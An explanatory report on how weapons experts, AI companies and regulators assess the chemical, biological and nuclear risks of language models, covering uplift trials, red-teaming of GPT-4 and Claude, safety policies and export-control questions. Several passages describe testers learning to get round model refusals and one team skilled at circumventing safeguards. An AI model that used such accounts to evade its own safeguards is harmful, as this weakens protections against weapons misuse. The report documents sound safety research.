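# How nonproliferation researchers, AI companies and regulators work together on the weapons risks of language models

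## Why weapons experts, AI developers and regulators need one another

Proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or of the materials, equipment and knowledge to make them, to states or groups that lack them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, matter here mainly because of the knowledge. A model that can explain a chemistry paper or find the mistake in a laboratory procedure does this for students every day, and it could do it for someone who wants a weapon. AI companies and regulators usually file the danger under CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

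No single organisation is well placed to judge how serious the danger is or what would reduce it. AI developers know their models but seldom know weapons, and few weapons specialists know the models. Governments hold secrets that most people in the other two groups are not allowed to see, and only governments can make law. Attempts to bring the three together began with outside tests of unreleased models and had led by April 2026 to a conference at Asilomar in California.

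### How states have slowed the spread of weapons

States have relied on treaties, inspections, export controls, secrecy and guarding materials. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, commits five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) to pursue disarmament and all other members to forgo nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and their use and requires members to destroy any they have, according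 to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*.

Compliance checks differ considerably between the treaties. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for the nuclear material in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons and verify that none has been diverted. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, and any member state can ask it to inspect any site in another member's territory at very short notice. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that the state being inspected may not refuse. The biological convention has no inspectorate, but a government that suspects a breach can consult the other members or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

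Export controls are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, technology or technical help to foreign countries or persons. A maker of night-vision goggles, for instance, may need one before shipping them abroad. These laws can also cover advice, which can complicate discussing weapons risks with an international team of AI engineers. That concern applies to the framework that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) produced in 2024.

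Governments keep information secret by classifying it, which restricts it by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know. A typical example is a submarine's patrol route, which the crew knows but their families do not.

Fewer states have nuclear weapons than many people expected. When governments were proposing the NPT, some forecasts had 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. There are nine today: the five recognised powers and four states outside the treaty, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2024) lists as India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. But the treaty is under strain. Its May 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026),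 after the 2015 and 2022 conferences had each failed over a different regional dispute. In November, Iran's Assembly of Experts called on the authorities to consider leaving the treaty, according to *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, a report by 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

### Material barriers and knowledge barriers

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have relied more on controlling material than on secrecy, writes Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Before their first test in 1945, the Manhattan Project's scientists already understood that there was no one "secret" to keep, because physicists everywhere would come to understand the principles. Material was easier to control because very few substances can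 fuel a nuclear weapon, they are hard to produce, and inspectors can count them.

Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) also treat the acquisition of weapons-usable material as the most significant technological barrier to building a nuclear weapon in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. A chatbot can explain nuclear physics well, but it cannot supply that material. Several interviewees nonetheless worried that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, might make it easier to produce the material in secret, although they also stressed how hard it is to create and run a weapons programme. Their worry is reasonable, since producing the material also takes knowledge.

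Biology gives an inspector less to count, because organisms reproduce and much of the equipment for working with them is standard in hospitals and universities. Knowledge and skill, which a language model might provide, make up more of the barrier to making a weapon, though experts disagree about how much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries, says some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures.

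Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between. Many toxic chemicals are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and weapons uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects swimming pools and goes into many industrial products, but attackers have also used it as a weapon. It is too widely used to lock away, so the Chemical Weapons Convention combines bans with declarations, inspections and limits on trade in listed chemicals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that testers of AI models have paid less attention to chemistry than to biology.

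These differences change what a developer should look for. For nuclear weapons, a model's help matters most where it would bring someone closer to obtaining the material or comes close to a government secret, and a state or well-funded group would most likely benefit. For biological weapons, the concern extends to individuals and includes small improvements in ordinary laboratory skills that would each look innocent alone.

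### Measuring what a model adds

The usual measure is uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the internet and other existing sources. To take a harmless example, if beginners need three attempts to bake a decent loaf with a chatbot and four with cookbooks and videos, the uplift is one attempt, regardless of how well the chatbot explains baking.

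Assessments of how much a language model adds to weapons risk depend largely on the baseline and the size of harm considered. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the model with search engines, open literature and community forums, and counts only scenarios aimed at causing a hundred or more casualties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for both uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, since measured uplift does not by itself establish when a company or government should act.

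The hardest part of uplift to measure is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, such as handling a pipette or keeping cells alive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet only or both the internet and leading language models. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the steps of a virology project.

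Only 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without completed the core sequence, a difference well within chance. The group with models did better at cell culture, 69% against 55%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in seeing how a thing is done.

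Lack of manual skill was only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about later ones. Models already help novices more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of digital problems, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this result with the small gains in laboratory work.

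Biosecurity specialists disagree about how reassuring the bench results are. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity group SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills and that inexperience is a weak safeguard. If they are right, better advice from models matters a great deal, but it matters less if hands-on skill is hard to acquire.

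Researchers cannot run a direct test to settle how much AI helps people make weapons. Such a study could breach national security law or the weapons conventions, and its results could be an information hazard, a risk that arises from true information becoming known. Researchers therefore often use harmless proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue about how far the results apply to weapons.

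### What each party knows and cannot see

Developers know what their models can do, including models they have not released, and they can see what users type. They monitor conversations with classifiers, separate programs that work like email spam filters, labeling each conversation as concerning or harmless so that the company can block or review it. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research that it had found in conversations with its Claude models (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Outside experts could not have found these cases because they cannot see the conversations.

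The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. The developer cannot see how people use the copies they download, such as when a hobbyist translates letters on a laptop with no internet connection. Users can also remove the model's safeguards.

Developers often cannot tell which of a model's answers would help an attacker. A page of fluent chemistry may be useless, or it may contain the one correction that a failing project needed. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, even after their own testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

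Weapons experts can make that judgement, or at least improve it, because they know where past programmes got stuck and which facts are already in textbooks. But unless a company gives them access, they see little more of the models than the public does. They also had to catch up on AI. Bajema (2024), in *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, a CNS primer for diplomats, recalls that until recently many in the field thought AI, being digital, would have little to do with physically making weapons.

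Governments can draw on the knowledge of their weapons laboratories and intelligence services, and they can compel, license and punish. But they do not build the leading models. At a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists convened in February 2026, participants said that policymakers often don't understand models in enough detail to write precise rules, while developers lack familiarity with nuclear operations. Several called this a translation problem. They were talking mostly about AI in nuclear command systems, but the description fits weapons proliferation at least as well. Classification makes the problem worse, because an official may recognise a dangerous answer but be forbidden to tell the company's engineers why it is dangerous.

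The main organisations are these:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are three of the leading Western developers.
- The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the safety association of the leading Western developers, and its member companies fund it.
- CNS is a research centre of the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California.
- The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats.
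- The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and for preventing their spread.
- The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models, belongs to Britain's science and technology department, as Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* notes.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, is its American counterpart.
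- The European Commission enforces the European Union's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models.

### Four forms of engagement

These organisations meet in four ways, which ask different things of them.

The first is testing a model. Outsiders may run an uplift study or do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful results from a system. For example, a supermarket might pay someone to try to talk its customer-service bot into giving away groceries. The developer has to give outsiders access to its model, sometimes before release, and the testers have to agree on what they may publish. The result is a judgement about one model, and it becomes outdated as quickly as the model does.

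A safeguard also has to work on live traffic. Experts specify what to catch, and engineers turn this into software, as Anthropic and the NNSA did with a classifier for nuclear conversations. This is hard because the same knowledge can have both civilian and weapons uses. A strict filter blocks chemistry teachers and reactor engineers, but loosening it for them also lets through more people seeking weapons.

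Workshops and conferences such as Asilomar let people compare assumptions and learn whom to contact, without committing them to anything. Participants at the February roundtable doubted that anyone could build an AI equivalent of the nuclear treaty system, but some saw recurring talks among experts as a plausible place to start.

Regulators can bind companies that don't want to take part. A company can promise certain safeguards once a model passes a certain threshold, but it can also rewrite that promise. A law is harder to escape, but it is also more difficult to draft. Legislators who want to restrict models that give "material uplift" must say how much uplift, for whom, and compared with what. To decide this, they need developers' test results and the judgement of weapons experts.

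## Outside experts test models for weapons risk, from GPT-4 to the biological thresholds

Weapons specialists first tested AI systems because a few people wanted to know whether the systems posed any weapons risk. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were using such tests to decide which safeguards a new model needed before release. This change took about three years and came mostly through the companies' own policies.

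### An invitation from Switzerland

Every two years the Swiss government holds a conference on how new science could affect the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Spiez Laboratory, the government's institute for protection against such weapons, helps run it. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, to talk about how someone could misuse its software, which the company's scientists had never considered.

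Their software proposes molecules that might work as medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. For the talk, the scientists had it search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it listed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although its training data contained none of these agents.

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company wrote up the exercise in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, who contributed in a personal capacity. They described the result but shared details of the method only with the journal's reviewers, and they made none of the molecules. The team also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

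The list of molecules was a long way from a weapon, because the toxicity scores were predictions and nobody checked whether a chemist could make the new compounds. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay called the fear unreasonable, since the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. He has a point, because attackers have rarely lacked designs. But the exercise worked well as engagement, because disarmament specialists put a question to people who had the tools to answer it, and those people then had to decide what was safe to publish.

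The drug software required a trained chemist. Language models might also help people without training, and this time the developers themselves sought out experts.

### GPT-4's outside testers

OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, the month it finished training the model and seven months before it released it. More than 50 experts in subjects from law to nuclear risk took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. (A system card describes a model's risks and how its developer tested for them.) The weapons testers covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They tested an early version with few safeguards and later versions whose safeguards were still in development.

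These testers researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 made the research faster, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was that the model could gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert. The testers also found that GPT-4 could criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials and point to suppliers more likely to break US export rules. A nonproliferation specialist is more likely than a software engineer to notice such abilities.

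The model's answers were often vague or wrong, especially the long ones, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI added that information alone is not enough to make a weapon, and that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model.

Few details of the testing are public. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the testers, described her part to Gaulkin (2023) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*. She spent about ten hours with the model, mostly with a version that lacked safety training. She asked about disinformation, hacking and corrupting military data, while other testers knew about chemical weapons and verifying nuclear warheads. "I didn't think it was that scary," she said. She valued the exercise mainly because it got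 policymakers and technologists talking to each other.

Ten hours of testing is enough to form an impression of a model but not to measure what it adds. OpenAI compared the model with search engines, which was a step towards measurement, but its account of the weapons testing does not give the number of questions or the average time saved. Gaulkin reports that there was no rigorous comparison of speed.

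In response to the testing, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice and added new classifiers to its monitoring, so the released version gave harmful answers less readily than the early one. OpenAI acknowledged that "many risks still remain". Ian Stewart, who runs the Washington office of CNS, was more worried about other developers, whose models might come without such safeguards.

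### Anthropic and Gryphon Scientific

Anthropic ran a longer test on a narrower subject. Over six months in 2023, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models' ability to give harmful biological information, according to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The text did not name the experts, but a link in Anthropic's announcement led to Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm.

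The experts first defined which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to pose a risk. These criteria matter because an attacker would need many correct answers that fit together, and one alarming answer is seldom enough. The experts then used the model through a secure interface without the monitoring that covers the public product, and learned how to get around the model's refusals. Anthropic turned some of their knowledge into automated tests that it could rerun on later models.

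Anthropic reported that its models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas it studied, but larger models did better. The company judged the danger small at the time but expected that, without safeguards, it could become real within two or three years. It changed its training to help its models better tell harmful from harmless biology, and it added classifiers to its public model.

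Anthropic kept the detailed findings secret and briefed governments and other developers privately. It also called for impartial third parties to run such tests in future. Five days before it published its account, it and other companies had promised at the White House to carry out internal and external security testing of their systems. The promise was voluntary, but leading developers were now expected to have experts test their models.

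Neither company's exercise had a proper control group, so neither could measure uplift. Two studies published in January 2024 tried to do so.

### Two studies of planning

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked teams to plan fictional biological attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three people, usually a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Each of the four scenarios was given to one team with only the internet and two teams that also had a language model. All the teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

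Plans from teams with a model scored an average of 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and none of the plans was sound enough for an attacker to act on.

Results from three further teams, all with access to a model, suggested that who was on a team mattered more than the tool. Two of the teams knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third, skilled at getting round safeguards, received the highest score, but Mouton and colleagues traced its success in biology mainly to careful reading of published research. Its score may also be too high, because it did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

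The study was so small that one unusual team could affect the results. In one scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the exercise's premise and scored poorly, which made the teams with models look better by comparison.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study with more people and shorter tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The company randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours.

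GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 100 participants the study could have detected only very large effects, so it did not rule out smaller ones.

The study also found no time saving, although the GPT-4 system card had treated faster research as a key risk ten months earlier. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because each task in the later study took about 20 to 30 minutes, which left little room to save several hours. But they show how much the measured time saving depends on the task that researchers choose.

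Another important difference was how the two studies handled safeguards. RAND's teams used models that refused many of their questions, and several teams gave up on them and went back to Google. OpenAI gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. RAND's study is therefore better evidence of how much a chatbot could have helped an attacker in 2023, while OpenAI's is better evidence of what GPT-4 could offer if its safeguards failed.

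Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organisations might have overstated their conclusions. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but it had examined only the writing of plans. His criticism is fair, because a study of planning cannot show that models are harmless in a laboratory. High scores in such a study are also limited evidence of danger, since someone who writes a good plan may be unable to carry it out.

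### Better than experts on paper

In 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, and 57 expert virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The best model did better than 94% of the expert virologists, even when each answered questions from their own specialty.

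Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the expert level on this test to comfortably above it within a year.

Novices can gain some of this ability from models when the whole task is done on a computer. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, worked with SecureBio on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the study in which models made novices about four times as accurate. Four of the study's eight problem sets also had scores from experts who had used the internet but no models, and novices with models beat those experts on three.

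But the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so some of the knowledge in the models' answers was missing from the novices' answers.

### Little gain at the bench

Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a weaker barrier than many people thought. Eight people are too few to settle that question, and Anthropic helped pay for a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

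Those two organisations also funded the trial of 153 novices that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and they had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so those filters cannot explain the weak result.

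Few participants in either group completed the core sequence of tasks, though specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% to succeed with the internet alone and 27% with models. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is consistent both with no effect and with an effect that would matter to a biosecurity official.

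The partial results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 63% of those without. The difference was statistically significant, but it came from a secondary analysis of one of several tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

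A model can beat virologists on a test and still help a beginner very little, partly because the expert who writes a test question describes the problem in the right terms and leaves out what does not matter. The Virology Capabilities Test also includes the correct statements, mixed in with false ones. A beginner in the lab has to notice that something is wrong and describe it before any model can help.

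A heating engineer can fix many boilers over the phone if the caller reads out the pressure and error code. A caller who says only that the radiators are cold will get worse advice and may not realise it.

Similarly, in the laboratory, participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but they asked for the right ones no more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a model's errors, which were common in the task that required analysing genetic sequences. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

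Participants who used the models heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture than those who used them lightly, so practice with models may matter less than expected. This weakens the argument that a more determined user would have done far better. However, all participants had only four hours of training, and a motivated person could become more skilled over months.

Written tests may therefore be more informative about people with some training, who can ask good questions and catch mistakes, while the laboratory trial is more informative about beginners. Neither covers a whole weapons project. The trial, for example, gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

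### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI could not wait for the trial because they had new models to release in 2025, and each had a written policy that tied safeguards to what a model could do.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into levels. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies once a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. It also applies when the company cannot rule this out, which was the reason Anthropic later applied it.

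Anthropic had run its own trials, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic reported that novices did somewhat better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. It also reported that outside experts disagreed about how much the model had improved. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet and made substantially fewer critical errors.

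Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, calling the step precautionary and saying that it could no longer confidently rule out the danger. It did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold. Twenty-two months earlier, it had warned, based on its work with biosecurity experts, that such risks might be two or three years away.

Outside experts also influenced what the safeguards were designed to prevent. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Deloitte among the organisations it consulted, and mentions an expert workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum. From these discussions Anthropic concluded that a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so it designed the protections mainly to prevent sustained assistance. Classifiers check conversations as they happen and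 block a narrow range of content, slower programs scan for misuse afterwards, and outsiders can earn rewards for reporting serious weaknesses. Some users with a legitimate need can get an exemption after manual vetting.

Anthropic accepts that it has less protection against an attacker who needs only a little help. Its assumption about how much help an attacker would need is a large one to rest on expert judgement, since no experiment has tested it. The company also admits that it cannot quantify the overall risk.

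OpenAI also added safeguards as a precaution, without proof that its models had enabled anyone to make a weapon. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, uses the label "High" for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In 2025, OpenAI applied the label to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, and then to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

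These decisions changed the consequences of an inconclusive test. In January 2024, OpenAI found a small gain that might have been due to chance, called it a starting point for more research and left GPT-4 on the market. Under the 2025 policies, a company with an unclear result had a reason to add protections, because it had to be able to rule out the danger. Expert testing had become a condition of release in a limited sense. Weapons experts could not veto a model, but a developer without convincing evidence that it was safe had to strengthen its safeguards before releasing it.

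Anthropic has since worked on improving the biology protections of a later model, Fable 5. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators and disclose the results, which the company had been doing voluntarily.

### The dispute over the evidence

Sceptics can doubt that these studies show models making a biological attack more likely, even if they accept that one would be terrible. Much of their case concerns the baseline. RAND had only one internet-only team for each scenario. OpenAI's students were older and better educated than it had intended, so they were a poor guide to what ordinary undergraduates could do. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, earlier trials of novices by developers had as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small,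 a few capable participants can make a model seem more powerful than it is.

The phrase "compared with the internet" is also harder to interpret now that search engines answer many questions with a language model. Both novice studies of 2026 had to keep AI summaries out of the control group's searches, so their baseline was a kind of search that ordinary users no longer experience. Anthropic measures added harm against the tools an attacker would have had in 2023. This fixed baseline is sensible for judging what AI as a whole has added, but it is much less useful for judging whether one more model makes a difference when similar ones are already available.

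A second complaint is that companies choose their own testers. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers it chose for GPT-4 mostly had advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its recruiting method probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who studies how to evaluate AI, told Gaulkin that internal testing can create pressure to "shove things under the rug".

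The pool of testers is also small. Gryphon Scientific's specialists wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks, and Anthropic's account of its own red teaming linked to the same firm. SecureBio helped create the leading virology test, advised Anthropic on threats and worked on the large study of novices. Few people have the right knowledge, so some overlap is hard to avoid, and there is no sign that it has led to dishonest results. But when the same people define the danger and measure it, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

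The laboratory trial shows how researchers can limit this problem. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the work began, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The trial was still not fully independent, because the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies fund, had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. The Forum had no authority over the trial's design. American and British government testing centres provide another check and have examined Anthropic's models before release, though under voluntary arrangements.

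Secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic withheld its detailed findings in 2023 and published its ASL-3 report with passages removed. OpenAI withheld most of its tasks and the full grading rules. Outside scientists therefore cannot repeat the work or judge whether the questions were good. The companies reply that publishing a list of dangerous questions and showing which answers score best would itself be an information hazard. That justifies withholding the questions, but not the number of participants, the testers' qualifications or the scores. OpenAI's 2024 study shows that a company can publish those while withholding the sensitive material.

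The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 specialists in Washington in June 2025. Several participants suggested making general findings public and sharing sensitive details through a protected channel. To show how slowly evidence reaches policymakers, one participant said that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and had used models built in 2022.

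That delay makes the reassuring results hard to use. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Sceptics can answer that this makes the fear impossible to disprove, since a better model is always on the way. Anthropic argues that an unlikely attack can still justify precautions if it could spread far beyond its first victims, as one with a virus could. That is a reasonable case for safeguards that barely hinder legitimate biology, but it weakens as they hinder more of it. The case then depends heavily on the size of the uplift, which nobody has measured well.

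## The 2024 Monterey framework and the export control question

Most of the early tests began when an AI company invited weapons experts in. In February 2024 CNS, the nonproliferation centre in Monterey, sought partners itself. Ian Stewart of its Washington office published *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (2024), a short note on how language models might help someone make a weapon, with a notice that CNS was "looking to engage with companies and regulators" in this field.

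The note also raised a legal problem that is still unsettled. Stewart warned that a company could be breaching export controls if its chatbot gives technical help to a foreign national. In June 2026 the US government used export control law to restrict access to a language model, the first time it is known to have done so, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models for everyone.

### Five questions and five pathways

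Stewart assumed that models sold to the public should not help anyone make CBRN weapons, even if governments and defence companies train specialised models for their own weapons work. Much of the testing at the time concerned chemistry and biology. He wanted a framework that would also fit nuclear weapons and missiles, so he kept it general and left a weapon-by-weapon study to later work.

He announced four questions to ask about a model and then listed five:

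1. Can it produce any output relevant to these weapons?
2. Does it add something new, such as tacit knowledge, or only repackage what is online?
3. Would it be reasonable and proportionate to expect the company to prevent that output?
4. Does any law, such as export control, forbid the output in some or all circumstances?
5. How practical is it to control the output, given the spread of open-source models?

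A developer can investigate relevance and added value by testing the model, as OpenAI had just done with GPT-4. Testing cannot establish what is fair to ask of a company, what the law forbids or whether a restriction would work, so the developer also needs lawyers, regulators and people who know how weapons programmes get help.

Stewart then named five pathways by which a model might assist: brainstorming a production process, giving technical assistance, writing code to evaluate designs or simulate steps, helping to design parts, and sending parts for manufacture. For someone building a canoe, the first would produce a list of steps and tools, and the last would place an order with a workshop.

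Stewart divided the obstacles into built-in and proactive mitigations. The built-in ones were weaknesses of the models at the time, which hallucinated, had not been trained to produce working designs or simulations, and had little specialist knowledge. This protection required no effort, but he warned that it might disappear quickly as models improved.

Stewart's main example of a proactive mitigation was a classifier, and he acknowledged its limits. Someone first has to identify examples of problematic output, and a classifier trained mainly on English may miss the same content in another language. The developer of an open-source model also cannot make anyone run a classifier alongside it.

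He also argued that restrictions must be proportionate, because each one blocks some legitimate work. A filter may stop a nonproliferation researcher from analysing a text about proliferation, so he suggested letting some such users bypass it under careful control. He also thought it would be disproportionate in most cases to stop a model from outlining production processes during brainstorming, because books and websites probably already describe them at that level.

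### What has changed since 2024

His view of brainstorming has held up worst. He called the value of a model's help with it limited and "likely nonconsequential", which was consistent with the RAND and OpenAI studies of early 2024. By May 2025, Anthropic had cited similar help, in the planning trial with Claude Opus 4, as part of its case for stronger safeguards.

Stewart also wrote that models generally lacked insight into particular domains and could not design real-world items. Models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have since made the first claim outdated. Anthropic has said its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Many design programs accept code as input, so a model that writes code well can design at least simple mechanical parts. Stewart expected that models would soon diagnose problems from images, and they now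 handle images well enough that Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game from screenshots alone.

Other parts of the note are still accurate. Stewart thought code was one of the most likely ways for models to help, and coding has become one of their greatest strengths. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). His doubts about tacit knowledge are consistent with the results of the laboratory trial of novices, at least for models of mid-2025. He was also right that the built-in protections would not last. Most of them are gone, so protection now depends more on the classifiers and the law.

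CNS then published Bajema's primer for policymakers and diplomats in December 2024, with support from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. Bajema had earlier suggested edits to Stewart's draft. The primer explains how generative AI developed, what people use it for, where it fails and how governments were starting to regulate it. An appendix covers how to write prompts, and a worksheet helps nonproliferation staff find uses for AI in their jobs.

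The primer is arranged by AI topic, so it did not supply the weapon-by-weapon study Stewart had asked for. Many diplomats did not know what these systems could do, and the primer addressed this more basic obstacle to engagement. Bajema presented it as part of a larger CNS programme of research and training. She also gave more space than Stewart to AI's benefits, such as detecting proliferation and supporting arms control verification.

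### What export law covers

Stewart claimed that technical assistance for CBRN, weapons-related and dual-use technologies "is export controlled", and that providing it to foreign nationals through a language model could therefore breach export controls. He did not say which rules he meant.

The main American rules for dual-use goods and knowledge are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The State Department controls military items and services, and the Energy Department controls certain nuclear technology. The EAR do not apply where another department has exclusive control, as BIS explains in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

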